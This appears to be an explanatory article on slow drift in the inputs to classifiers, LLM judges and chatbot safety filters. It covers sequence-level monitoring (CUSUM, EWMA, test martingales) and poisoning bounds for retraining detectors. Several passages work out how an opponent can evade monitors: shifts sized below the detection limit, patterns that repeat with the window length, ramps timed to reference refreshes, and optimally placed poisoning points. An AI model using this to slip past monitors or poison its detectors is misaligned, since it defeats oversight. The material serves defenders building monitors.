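# Slow drift in the inputs of AI classifiers and graders: how it escapes item-by-item review and how monitoring of the whole sequence detects it

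## What slow drift is and why item-by-item review misses it

Slow drift is a change in a stream of data that happens in steps too small to stand out in any single item. It matters for automated systems that sort or score items one at a time, such as mail filters, fraud detectors, essay-scoring programs and the safety filters that screen requests to chatbots. Such a system can pass every item in a long sequence as ordinary even though the last items are very different from the first.

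A classifier is a model that gives an item a score, then sorts the item into a class by comparing the score with a threshold. SpamAssassin, a free mail filter that many mail servers use, works this way. It puts each incoming message through a list of tests, and each test the message triggers adds or subtracts points. If the total score reaches a threshold, 5 by default, the filter marks the message as spam. A grader is a person or model that scores the quality of work against a standard, as a teacher does with essays. An LLM judge is a grader built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

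Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms, in which legitimate messages are marked as spam, but lets more spam through. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, on jmason.ie, notes that for most people a false alarm is much worse than missed spam. SpamAssassin's developers describe a threshold of 5 as "quite aggressive", suggest 8 or 10 for an internet provider, and advise against automatically deleting anything that scores below 15. Operators therefore tend to set the threshold well above the scores of ordinary mail, so ordinary mail can change a good deal without reaching it.

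### What can drift, how fast, and who steers it

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines drift as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between two times, where X is an item's features and Y is its correct label. This definition covers at least three kinds of drift.

- **The inputs** can drift: P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of each label given the features, stays put. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector whose training pictures all come from sunny days. Snow changes the pictures, but a car is still a car.
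- **The share of each class** can drift: P(Y) changes while each class keeps its own character, so that P(X | Y) stays the same. Spam might fall from half of all mail to a tenth without any change in how spam reads.
- **The relation between input and correct label** can drift: P(Y | X) changes. Webb's group uses tax law, where a new statute makes yesterday's compliant return non-compliant.

The literature's names for these are inconsistent, so plain descriptions are safer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in class shares alone, while Webb and colleagues list the same phrase as a synonym for a change in P(Y | X).

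The three also overlap. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing the phrase has a 91% chance of being spam. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail, the same message has a 53% chance, so the right verdict is much less certain even though the wording hasn't changed.

Researchers use "drift" for any change, fast or slow, although *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that most dictionaries reserve the word for a slow process. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt if the change from one stable state to the next takes no longer than a chosen limit, and extended otherwise. For example, a market crash is abrupt and a recession is extended. Their definition of gradual drift is more useful here. Let D(t, u) be a distance between the distributions at times t and u. The drift is gradual if D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ at every time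 t during the drift, where ν is a short period and μ is a small allowance. This limits how far the distribution can move in each period but not its total movement, so after k periods it may have moved by as much as kμ.

Slow drift is nearly the opposite of an outlier, which is a single item that looks anomalous while the distribution stays the same. Item-by-item review is good at catching outliers, but in slow drift the distribution moves and no item has to look anomalous.

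Drift can be natural, as when vocabulary changes, sensors age or customers move away, or hostile, when someone steers it to obtain a wrong verdict. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) give three characteristics of hostile drift: only the malicious class changes, the direction of change depends on the particular classifier because the attacker has probed it first, and the aim is always to make that classifier fail. Most methods for handling drift treat it as a benign change that a model update will fix. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that this approach fails against an attacker who also tries to stay hidden from the drift detector. In the worst case, the attacker copies legitimate items so closely that retraining on the same features cannot separate the classes again.

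### A shift that single items hide

Suppose a classifier's scores on normal items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier flags any item that scores above 3. It then flags about 0.14% of normal items. If all scores shift upward by 0.5, the flag rate rises more than fourfold, to about 0.6%. But in a run of 100 items, the expected number of flags rises only from 0.14 to 0.6, and more often than not there will be no flags.

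The shift is much easier to detect in the average of the same 100 items. The standard error of a mean of n independent scores is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100, so a shift of 0.5 puts the mean 5 standard errors from normal. An alarm that triggers when the mean exceeds 0.3, or 3 standard errors, would catch the shift about 98% of the time.

| Rule | Scores normal | Scores shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
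| Flag one item above 3 | 0.14% | 0.62% |
| At least one such flag in 100 items | 13% | 46% |
| Flag one item above 1 | 16% | 31% |
| Mean of 100 items above 0.3 | 0.14% | 98% |

The third row shows that the obvious remedy, a stricter threshold, does not work. With the threshold at 1, the classifier flags a sixth of all items even when nothing is wrong, and a reviewer who looks at one flagged item still has almost no way to tell which of the two streams it came from. Each score carries only a little information about the drift, so detecting it requires combining many scores.

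Per-item review judges each item alone, while sequence-level monitoring tests many items together, in order, for evidence that their distribution or direction has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" In Xie's general form, each item yields a score, and the monitor computes a running statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic passes a limit b. Raising b lowers the false-alarm rate (how often the monitor alarms when nothing has changed) but lengthens the detection delay (the number of items between the start of the change and the alarm). Two ways to build the statistic are CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, and test martingales, which track the accumulated evidence against "no change".

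Industrial laboratories have long used control charts to monitor their test methods. Carson and Al-Ghamdi (2016), in *Control Charts for Monitoring Test Method Performance*, recommend a chart of single results for catching shifts larger than about 1.5 standard deviations, plus a chart that combines each result with earlier ones if smaller shifts matter. Their example is a refinery test in which technicians measured the same control material once a week, 55 times in all. The chart of single results showed no large upset, though 11 consecutive points sat below the center line. A weighted running average signaled a change from sample 45 onward. Carson and Al-Ghamdi keep both charts because averaging would delay the alarm for a large, sudden fault.

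The example above used one small step for simplicity. In a true slow drift, the mean changes gradually, so it matters which items or scores the monitor treats as normal and compares new items with. These are the reference set. If the mean starts at 0 and rises by 0.0005 per item, after 2,000 items it is a full standard deviation higher. When a monitor compares the latest 100 items (a sliding window) with the 100 just before them, the expected difference is 0.05, about a third of a standard error, and it stays that size for as long as the drift lasts. The same latest window is almost 10 standard errors from the original mean. A reference set that moves with the stream can therefore miss slow drift, just as per-item review does. A fixed reference set becomes outdated, and harmless seasonal change will eventually trigger an alarm.

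The arithmetic assumes independent scores, but similar scores cluster in real streams. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the standard error of the 100-item mean grows from 0.1 to about 0.17 and the 5 standard errors shrink to 2.9. An alarm on the mean shows only that the scores have moved, not which items are responsible or whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. Sethi and Kantardzic complain that detectors that monitor unlabeled inputs react to any change, harmful or not, and that the resulting false alarms waste labeling effort and make users trust the monitor less.

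### Three kinds of system

How drift harms a system depends on what the system does with the items it has already seen. SpamAssassin can behave in any of three ways, depending on its settings.

A spam filter with learning and sender history switched off is a fixed classifier, meaning that its parameters and threshold do not change while it is in use. Its accuracy can still fall if the inputs change to a kind it judges badly, as when spammers adopt wording that none of its tests cover. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a safety classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until correct labels arrive, which may take days or weeks in production. But because a fixed classifier scores inputs the same way in January and June, its scores from those months are comparable, and a monitor can look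 for movement in them.

A retraining detector updates itself from the inputs it receives. SpamAssassin, for example, has a statistical component that learns word patterns. By default, the filter trains this component on any message that scores below 0.1 as legitimate mail and any message above 12 as spam, "without user intervention", according to SpamAssassin's documentation. The filter excludes the component's own points when it selects these messages, which prevents the component from directly reinforcing its own classifications. But SpamAssassin's *Basic Configuration* warns that spam which slips past all the rules can still enter training as legitimate mail. The boundary then moves with the inputs, and later items of the same kind look more normal than the first ones did. Someone who supplies inputs to move the boundary is poisoning the detector, and how far they can move it is partly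 a mathematical question. This drift is hard to monitor because the scores can stay flat as the inputs change, since the detector producing them has changed too.

The third kind is a judge that retains context. Its parameters stay fixed, but its standard shifts with its recent inputs. SpamAssassin's optional sender-history feature is a crude version, which pulls each message's score toward the average of the sender's past scores. The documentation for the current plugin, TxRep, gives an example of how its predecessor worked. A sender's first message scores −5 and the second scores +10, double the spam threshold. The older plugin moves the second score halfway back toward the history, to 2.5, and the message passes. It would make the same adjustment after one good message or a thousand. TxRep takes the number of earlier messages into account, so a single good message lowers the next score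 much less, but a long good record can still lower it a lot. According to the same documentation, a sender's history could nearly cancel the effect of new rules under the older plugin, even when an administrator had written those rules to catch a new pattern.

Earlier items can also affect people's judgments. Observers usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but Levari and colleagues found that people loosened their standard as targets became rarer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, describes both effects and notes that feedback after each answer can influence which one appears. With LLM judges, a single number in the context may be enough to shift the marks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a direct test in which the judge gets the same task,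 answer and rubric with and without a low score from an earlier round. If the earlier score had no effect, the average marks would match.

A hosted grader can also change when its supplier replaces the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The essays had not drifted, but someone looking at a chart of the scores could think they had.

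### What theorems, experiments and observation can each show

Some of the evidence about slow drift is mathematical proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves which changes a detector must miss if it compares two windows of data. If the two are adjacent sliding windows of equal length, the detector misses exactly the changes that repeat with a period of one window, however large they are. The proof assumes an idealized stream with no sampling noise, so it doesn't show how quickly a real detector would catch other changes.

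Experiments can show how quickly a monitor detects drift, because the experimenter knows when the change began. The experimenter can also run the same stream without the change to count false alarms. The weakness of these experiments is that the change is artificial. Leong tested a monitor on four classifiers and five types of shift, but acknowledges that the shifted material was mostly harmful prompts compared with a harmless reference, so the results measure how well the monitor detects an artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic closer to real use, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times higher until it was recalibrated.

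Observing systems in use captures real traffic and real opponents, but it provides no known starting point and usually no second copy of the stream in which nothing changed. Correct labels arrive late or only for a small sample. When scores move, the work, the grader and the mix of users may all have changed in the same month. Recorded cases also tend to be the ones somebody caught, because a slow drift that nobody noticed leaves no incident report.

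## Mathematical results on detecting a slow change

The mathematical theory of how quickly a monitor can detect a change grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. In its standard model, scores follow one distribution up to some unknown item and another afterwards.

Comparing two monitors' detection delays is fair only if they have the same false-alarm rate. The usual measure of that rate is A, the mean number of items between false alarms when nothing has changed. The first false alarm often comes sooner than this average. With A = 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 normal items is roughly 63%.

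The numbers below are calculated with A = 10,000, assuming that the scores are independent, that they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change, and that the change affects only the mean.

### Three control charts

The oldest chart, Walter Shewhart's, raises an alarm when a single score passes a limit. A normal score exceeds 3.72 once in 10,000 items on average, so that is the limit for A = 10,000. If the mean jumps by 3 standard deviations, the alarm comes after about 4 items on average, but if it moves by only 0.5, the average wait is about 1,550 items. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) attributes the slow detection of small shifts to the chart's use of only the current measurement. Per-item review has the same limitation.

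An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) uses past scores too. After each score x, the chart updates its average E:

E = (1 − λ) × (previous E) + λ × x

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a small λ makes E depend on many past scores. On normal scores, the long-run standard deviation of E is √(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.02 this is about 0.1, so a lasting shift of 0.5 eventually moves E about 5 standard deviations from normal. A small λ also makes E slow to respond. With λ = 0.02, E has covered only 64% of the distance after 50 items at the new level. The weighted running average that revealed the shift in the refinery test was a chart of this kind.

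The British statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at 0:

S = max(0, S + deviation − allowance)

The deviation is the score minus its normal mean. The chart subtracts a small allowance from each deviation before adding it to S, so S tends to fall while the scores are normal. If S would go below 0, the chart sets it to 0, and it raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. For example, with an allowance of 0.25, deviations of 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 move S from 0 to 0.15, then to 0 (because 0.15 − 0.55 is negative), then to 0.65 and 1.0. None of these scores is unusual, but a long run of slightly high ones will push S to the limit, which is about 13 for A = 10,000.

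The best allowance for detecting a shift of d is d/2, because CUSUM then adds up evidence for the shift. The log evidence from a score x is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability density under the shifted bell curve to its density under the unshifted one. This equals d(x − d/2), which is the deviation minus the allowance, multiplied by d. The total log evidence falls by d²/2 per item on average before the change and rises by d²/2 per item afterwards.

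The reset to 0 is just as important, because without it a long normal period would push the total far below zero, and a real change would first have to bring it back up. With the reset, S measures the evidence for a change that began at whichever past item gives the highest total.

### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM began as a practical method and was proved optimal later. In 1971 the Caltech statistician Gary Lorden defined a monitor's delay as its average delay in the worst case, over every possible starting time for the change and every possible run of scores before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries* that Lorden showed CUSUM approaches the smallest such delay among all monitors with the same A as A grows. Fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every A.

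Lorden's criterion suits hostile drift, though it can look too pessimistic. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Moustakides later showed that it describes an adversary who watches the scores and picks the worst moment to start the change. The result doesn't cover an adversary who also tailors the size of the change to the monitor.

To first order, the delay is the evidence the monitor needs, ln A, divided by the evidence each item brings, d²/2:

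delay ≈ 2 ln(A)/d²

For A = 10,000 this gives about 74 items at d = 0.5 and 1,840 at d = 0.1. "First order" means that the ratio of the true delay to the formula approaches 1 as A grows with d held fixed. At realistic values of A, the formula can be a long way off. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for a process under continuous observation:

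A = (2/d²)(eᵇ − b − 1) and delay = (2/d²)(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

Here b is the alarm limit, measured in log evidence. One solves the first equation for b and substitutes the result into the second. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), the same three researchers proved that these formulas also hold for item-by-item scores in the limit of small shifts.

| Lasting shift d | Single-point chart | CUSUM, first-order rule | CUSUM, full formula |
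|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,550 items | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 1,840 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 9,600 | 184,000 | 5,630 |

At d = 0.1, the first-order rule gives a detection delay three times too high. At d = 0.01, it gives 184,000 items, which cannot be right because a false alarm would come long before then.

These delays also require the right allowance. With an allowance of 0.25, which suits a shift of 0.5, CUSUM needs about 1,500 items to detect a lasting shift of 0.1, because S still falls on average after the change and reaches the limit only by chance. Lorden's remedy was a generalized likelihood ratio rule, which compares every possible starting item and shift size and uses the best fit. Its first-order delay is the same as if the shift size were known. But the rule has no simple recursion, so in its basic form the monitor has to store the whole history.

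### A steady ramp against a fixed reference

A slow drift has no single d. Suppose instead that the mean rises by s per item, so that at the i-th item after the drift begins it equals s × i. A score whose mean has moved by m adds m²/2 to the expected log evidence, if the monitor knows what m should be. The first n items therefore contribute

½s²(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ s²n³/6

An alarm needs about ln A of evidence. Setting the two equal gives

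n ≈ (6 ln(A)/s²)^(1/3)

By then the mean has moved by s × n, or (6s ln A)^(1/3).

| Ramp s per item | Items until alarm | Movement of the mean by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 1,770 | 0.18 |

Evidence of a steady drift grows with the cube of time, because items accumulate and their average deviation increases. A drift that is ten times slower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect, so the mean has moved less than half as far when the alarm comes.

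When monitoring uses a fixed reference, an opponent who wants to move the mean by a full standard deviation before the expected alarm has to increase the drift rate to about 0.018 standard deviations per item and finish within about 55 items. This is nearly the opposite of the intuition that a slower change is easier to hide.

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove the general result behind this calculation. If expected evidence grows as a function g(n) after the change, no monitor can have a worst-case delay shorter than g⁻¹(ln A), to first order, and a version of CUSUM achieves this bound. For a ramp, g(n) is s²n³/6.

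Page's one-line recursion can no longer compute the ideal statistic, because the expected deviation depends on when the drift began. The same paper illustrates this with the scores 1, 0 and 10, in a model where the mean grows exponentially after the change. After two scores, the most likely starting point is the second item. After the third, it moves back to the first item, whose evidence a simple recursion would already have discarded. The paper instead compares all the starting points within a recent window, which must be at least as long as the expected delay, or about 381 items for a ramp of 0.001.

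In practice, a plain CUSUM with a fixed allowance may be good enough. With an allowance of 0.25 and a ramp of 0.001, the mean passes 0.25 after 250 items, and S starts to climb steadily. S reaches the limit about 160 items later, so the alarm comes after roughly 410 items. This estimate ignores noise, but it suggests that not knowing the slope adds little delay.

The ramp result rests on several assumptions:

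- The monitor knows the normal distribution exactly, and that distribution would have stayed put without the drift.
- The ideal statistic also uses the true slope. Liang and colleagues have a version for an unknown slope, with the same first-order delay under further conditions.
- Scores are independent. With the correlation from the earlier example (0.5 between neighboring scores), an item carries about a third as much evidence. The best delay for a lasting shift then triples, but for a ramp it grows by only about 44%. A monitor that ignores the correlation will also raise more false alarms than its nominal A allows.
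- The figures are first-order approximations, so they may be too high, as they were for a lasting shift.

### When the reference moves too

As the earlier example of adjacent windows showed, a reference set that moves with the stream can miss a slow ramp. With two windows of 100 items each and a ramp of 0.001 standard deviations per item, the expected difference between the window means stays at about 0.7 standard errors. It is no larger after 10,000 items, when the stream has moved by 10 standard deviations.

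The expected difference from a fixed reference passes 4 standard errors after roughly 450 items if the reference mean is known exactly, or after about 615 if it is estimated from a sample of 100 items.

Comparing adjacent windows can still detect the ramp. The ramp raises the chance that any one comparison exceeds 4 standard errors from about 0.003% to 0.05%, so an alarm will come eventually, but probably after the stream has moved very far. Lengthening the windows to about 320 items each raises the expected difference to 4 standard errors. But at any window length, a slow enough ramp stays below the noise, and long windows delay the response to sudden changes.

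Many operators compromise by refreshing a fixed reference now and then. The ramp formula gives a rough estimate of how much drift can go undetected as a result. Suppose an operator re-estimates the normal mean every 1,000 items and restarts the monitor. A ramp slower than about 0.00024 standard deviations per item will then usually reach the next refresh before it triggers an alarm. It can move the mean by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation between refreshes, and by more than two standard deviations over ten of them. With a refresh every 10,000 items, the movement that usually escapes detection falls to about 0.07 standard deviations per refresh, but natural drift has longer to build up and cause alarms. No choice of window lets an operator distinguish natural drift from hostile drift, or changed inputs from a changed grader, which is one reason to use anchor sets.

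Hinder and colleagues' theorem, which ignores sampling noise, describes a different way for drift to escape detection. A detector that compares pairs of windows misses a change if and only if every possible event has the same average probability in both windows of every pair. This is because the detector measures the distance between the average distributions in the two windows, and a proper distance is zero exactly when the distributions are identical. The choice of windows therefore determines which changes the detector misses, whatever proper distance it uses.

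| Windows compared | Changes the detector misses, without noise |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A sliding window and a fixed initial reference | Any pattern that, after the reference period, repeats once per window length and has the same average as the reference |
| A sliding window and a reference that grows to include everything so far | Any change during the initial period, if the stream then stays constant at that period's average |

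Some detectors update only after each full chunk of data, and these can miss any change that fits inside a chunk.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 items, using a sliding window of 100 items and an initial reference of either 100 or 150. They built streams that particular detectors should miss, ran each setup 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value in each run, which should be near 0 if the detector works. On a periodic stream, comparing adjacent windows failed to detect the change, with the smallest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs. A fixed reference of 100 items also failed, but one of 150 items detected the change essentially every time, because the average over 150 items no longer matched the average over one period. The results agreed with the theory in all but one case.

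A steady ramp is not in the table because it neither repeats nor balances out. The averages of adjacent windows always differ slightly on a ramp, so comparing them would detect it immediately if there were no noise. In practice, the comparison misses a ramp only because the difference is small compared with sampling error. More data per window therefore helps detect a ramp, but it does not help detect a pattern that repeats with the window. For periodic patterns, it helps to run two detectors with different windows, because the pair misses only changes that both would miss.

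Operators can also use the theorem. Hinder and colleagues used pressure readings to look for leaks in a water network where demand follows a weekly cycle. The detector reacted to weekends when its windows were one day long. Using one-week windows largely cancelled out the weekly cycle, so the detector mainly picked up the leak.

### Checking after every item

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If the operator runs one on each week's new items, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Retesting all the data so far after every new item also makes a false alarm certain eventually. Xie raises the same problem for language models, where people query a system repeatedly and use its outputs selectively.

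One workaround is to set the alarm limit by simulation. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest value of the statistic in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. This controls false alarms over streams of about the same length, but not necessarily over much longer ones.

Test martingales solve the problem with a betting argument. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against "no change". Scores lie between 0 and 1, and their mean before any change is μ₀. Before each score x arrives, the gambler chooses a stake λ using only earlier scores. The capital is then multiplied by 1 + λ(x − μ₀), with λ small enough that the capital can't go negative. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it, whatever stake the gambler chooses. A process with this property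 is called a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital in such a game *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Because the game is fair, the expected final capital is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 1/α cannot be more than α. An alarm set at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the operator checks the capital after every item and can stop at any time.

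Suppose scores normally average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gambler always stakes λ = 1. A score of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.3 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.9. If the mean rises to 0.3, the capital grows by about 8% per item and reaches 100 after about 60 items.

CUSUM is closely related to this betting method. When the monitor knows both distributions, the best bet multiplies the capital by the likelihood ratio of each score, and the log evidence in CUSUM is the logarithm of that capital. The two methods differ in when the evidence starts to accumulate. A gambler who has bet on a shift of 0.5 through 1,000 normal items has lost almost everything, and would typically need another 1,000 items after the change to recover the starting capital of 1. CUSUM's resets avoid this loss, but CUSUM then guarantees only the mean time between false alarms and no longer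 limits the probability of ever having one.

Lorden's 1971 proof connects the two guarantees. It uses any test whose chance of ever stopping falsely is at most α to build a monitor, which starts a fresh copy of the test at every item and raises an alarm when the first copy stops. According to a theorem that Bartroff and Tartakovsky restate, this monitor has A of at least 1/α. Its average delay for a change at the very start is no longer than that of the original test.

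The gambler can also add up the capital of all the copies. Each new item adds a stake of 1, so the expected total after n normal items is n. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches A, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least A items. Liang and colleagues use this argument to control false alarms under a drifting mean, where the usual CUSUM recursion fails.

E-detectors generalize the idea. An e-detector is any nonnegative running statistic whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of items seen, whatever rule decides when to stop. The operator doesn't need to know the full distribution of scores before or after the change. For bounded scores, it can be enough to know an upper limit on the mean score before the change.

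Conformal test martingales need even fewer assumptions, since they don't require a known mean or a bell curve. They rank each new item by how unusual it is among the items so far. If the items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these ranks behave like independent uniform random numbers, and the gambler bets that they don't. Leong cites a weighted version by Prinster and colleagues that also adapts online to changes in the inputs.

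But ranking items against the past makes the reference set grow with the stream. If a ramp begins with the first item, the average of the past has drifted half as far as the current item. The gap between them still widens, unlike the gap between adjacent windows, but only half as fast as it would against a fixed reference. After a sudden shift, the gap shrinks as shifted items join the past, so a test that misses the change early may never detect it. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a deployed language model. Xie doubts that it holds when users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the system.

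All guarantees of this kind hold only if the description of "normal" is correct. Leong acknowledges that the betting test in that study used a mean estimated from 500 stored scores, although the theory requires the true mean. In the example above, the mean of 500 scores would typically be off by about 0.01. If the true mean is 0.21 but the gambler believes it is 0.20, well-chosen small stakes would build the capital to 100 within several thousand items, even though nothing has changed.

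### The square-root limit

So far the size of the shift has been given, but an opponent who knows A could choose it. Ramtin and colleagues study an opponent who picks a lasting shift that gets smaller as the operator makes false alarms rarer. The outcome depends on how the size of the shift compares with 1/√A.

If A is the average time between false alarms, CUSUM detects a shift much larger than 1/√A well before a typical false alarm. If the shift equals 1/√A, the expected delay is about 0.56A. If the shift shrinks faster than 1/√A as A grows, the delay approaches A, so the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would. CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's criterion, so no other monitor with the same A has a shorter worst-case delay.

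The square root comes from the standard error of a mean, 1/√n, because a monitor cannot reliably detect a shift much smaller than that from n items. An operator who accepts one false alarm every A items effectively has about A items in which to detect the shift.

In the discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove the same limit for item-by-item scores and extend it to changes in variance. With A = 10,000, an increase of around 0.01 in the variance is as hard to detect as a shift of around 0.01 in the mean. They also find a similar limit for exponentially distributed scores.

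An opponent can delay detection by making the shift smaller, but a smaller shift does less damage per item. In the continuous-time paper, damage is the shift multiplied by the delay, and the largest possible damage grows only as √A. For A = 10,000, the exact formulas give a worst-case shift of about 0.034, which CUSUM detects after about 2,260 items. The damage is then about 77, compared with 25 for a shift of 0.5 and 56 for a shift of 0.01. If the operator makes false alarms four times rarer, the worst-case damage doubles.

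The harm from a shift of 0.034 standard deviations depends on whether it accumulates across items. A thief who skims a little from every transaction gains in proportion to the total, but someone who needs a single item to cross a threshold gains almost nothing from a shift that small.

A drift can also fade after it starts. Liang and colleagues show that their method still works if the evidence per item falls slowly enough, but fails if it falls as 1/n, where n counts the items since the change. The total evidence then grows only logarithmically, which is too slow for a useful alarm. For a shift in the mean, the evidence per item falls as 1/n when the shift shrinks as 1/√n.

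In practice, the size of the reference set will often limit detection first. The mean of a 500-item reference set has a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations, which is larger than the worst-case shift of 0.034. A monitor using that set can't reliably distinguish such a shift from an error in its baseline, however many new items it checks.

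## Mathematical results on how far a retraining detector can be moved

Mathematicians can calculate exactly how many hostile items it takes to move one simple retraining detector's definition of normal to a chosen point.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that represents each item as a point in space. The detector accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance r of the center, which is the mean of the detector's data. It then updates the center using only the points it accepts. Several network intrusion detection tools have worked this way.

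The opponent wants the detector to accept a target point that currently lies outside the radius. They can add points but can't change or delete existing ones, and they know the algorithm and always know where the center is. The displacement D is how far the center has moved toward the target, measured in radii. A target 4 radii from the original center is 3 radii beyond the boundary, so the opponent needs D = 3.

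The best hostile point always lies where the line from the center to the target crosses the boundary, because the detector would reject a point farther out and a nearer one would move the center less. Every hostile point is therefore exactly r from the current center and gets the same score throughout the attack. The distance of these points from the original center would grow from 1 radius to about 4.

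### When every new item is hostile

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and keeps all its data. The i-th hostile point is then one of n + i points, so it moves the center by 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these steps gives

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The opponent therefore needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,100.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in the number of points an attack needs. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) also considers a detector that retrains in rounds. One round can move the center by at most one radius, however many points the opponent sends, and an attack spread over more rounds needs fewer points. If the detector has no clean data at the start, moving the center three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds,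 but only about 10 over ten rounds. Against a monitor with a fixed reference, by contrast, a slower ramp had moved the mean less by the time the monitor raised an alarm.

A detector that keeps everything adapts more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of retraining. The usual alternative is to keep the amount of data fixed at n. In the version that is easiest to analyze, each new point replaces a copy of the current mean, which makes the center an exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 1/n. Every hostile point now moves the center by 1/n radii, no matter how many came before it:

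D = i/n

A displacement of 3 takes 3,000 points. Removing a random old point gives the same result on average.

A true sliding window drops the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar, but working through the recursion shows that it is worse for the defender. The window drops the honest points first, and those were keeping the center near its starting position. After 1,000 hostile points the displacement is therefore about 1.72 instead of 1, and reaching D = 3 takes only about 1,670 points.

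Dropping the old point nearest to each new one keeps the data varied, but in simulations with 100 starting points, the center still moved in proportion to the number of hostile points. It moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with enough dimensions this rule did worse than replacing the mean.

| Displacement needed | All data kept | Mean replaced | Oldest point dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
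| 0.18 radii | 197 points | 180 | 166 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

These figures are for n = 1,000. Keeping all the data makes a big difference for distant targets but almost none for a target just outside the boundary.

### When most items are honest

Usually an opponent supplies only some of the input. Let v be the probability that the next item is hostile, and suppose that honest items are centered on the original mean and that the detector always accepts them. A hostile item pushes the center forward by 1/n radii. An honest item pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the center moves away. The two balance when

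v = (1 − v) × D, or D = v/(1 − v)

The expected displacement starts at 0 and rises toward this ceiling without exceeding it. At v = 5% the ceiling is about 0.053 radii, so the expected displacement can't reach 3 radii, however long the attack lasts. Raising the ceiling to 3 radii would take a hostile share of 75%.

The center could move farther than average by chance, but not much farther. For n = 1,000 and v = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound limits the long-run standard deviation of D to about 0.024 radii.

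The assumption that the detector always accepts honest items is optimistic. As the center moves, some honest items fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back, so the hostile share of accepted items rises. In this model all honest items lie within one radius of the original center, so if the center moved more than two radii, the detector would reject them all and the opponent would have full control.

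The remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, which here means the share of honest items that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit f, the operator restores an earlier safe center and stops the updates. Below that limit, the honest pull is at least (1 − v)(1 − f) × D, and losing the rejected items can bias the rest toward the target by at most f(1 − v). The ceiling becomes

D ≤ (v + f(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − f))

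With v = 5%, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058, and a limit of 5% would raise it to about 0.108. The proof also assumes that honest data is symmetric about the center along the direction of attack. The analysis covers only an opponent who takes the largest possible step each time.

### A check on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on requests to web servers at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. The journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* describes ten days of traffic with 145,069 requests, from which they sampled 2,950. Their targets were 69 attack samples from 20 known exploits. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

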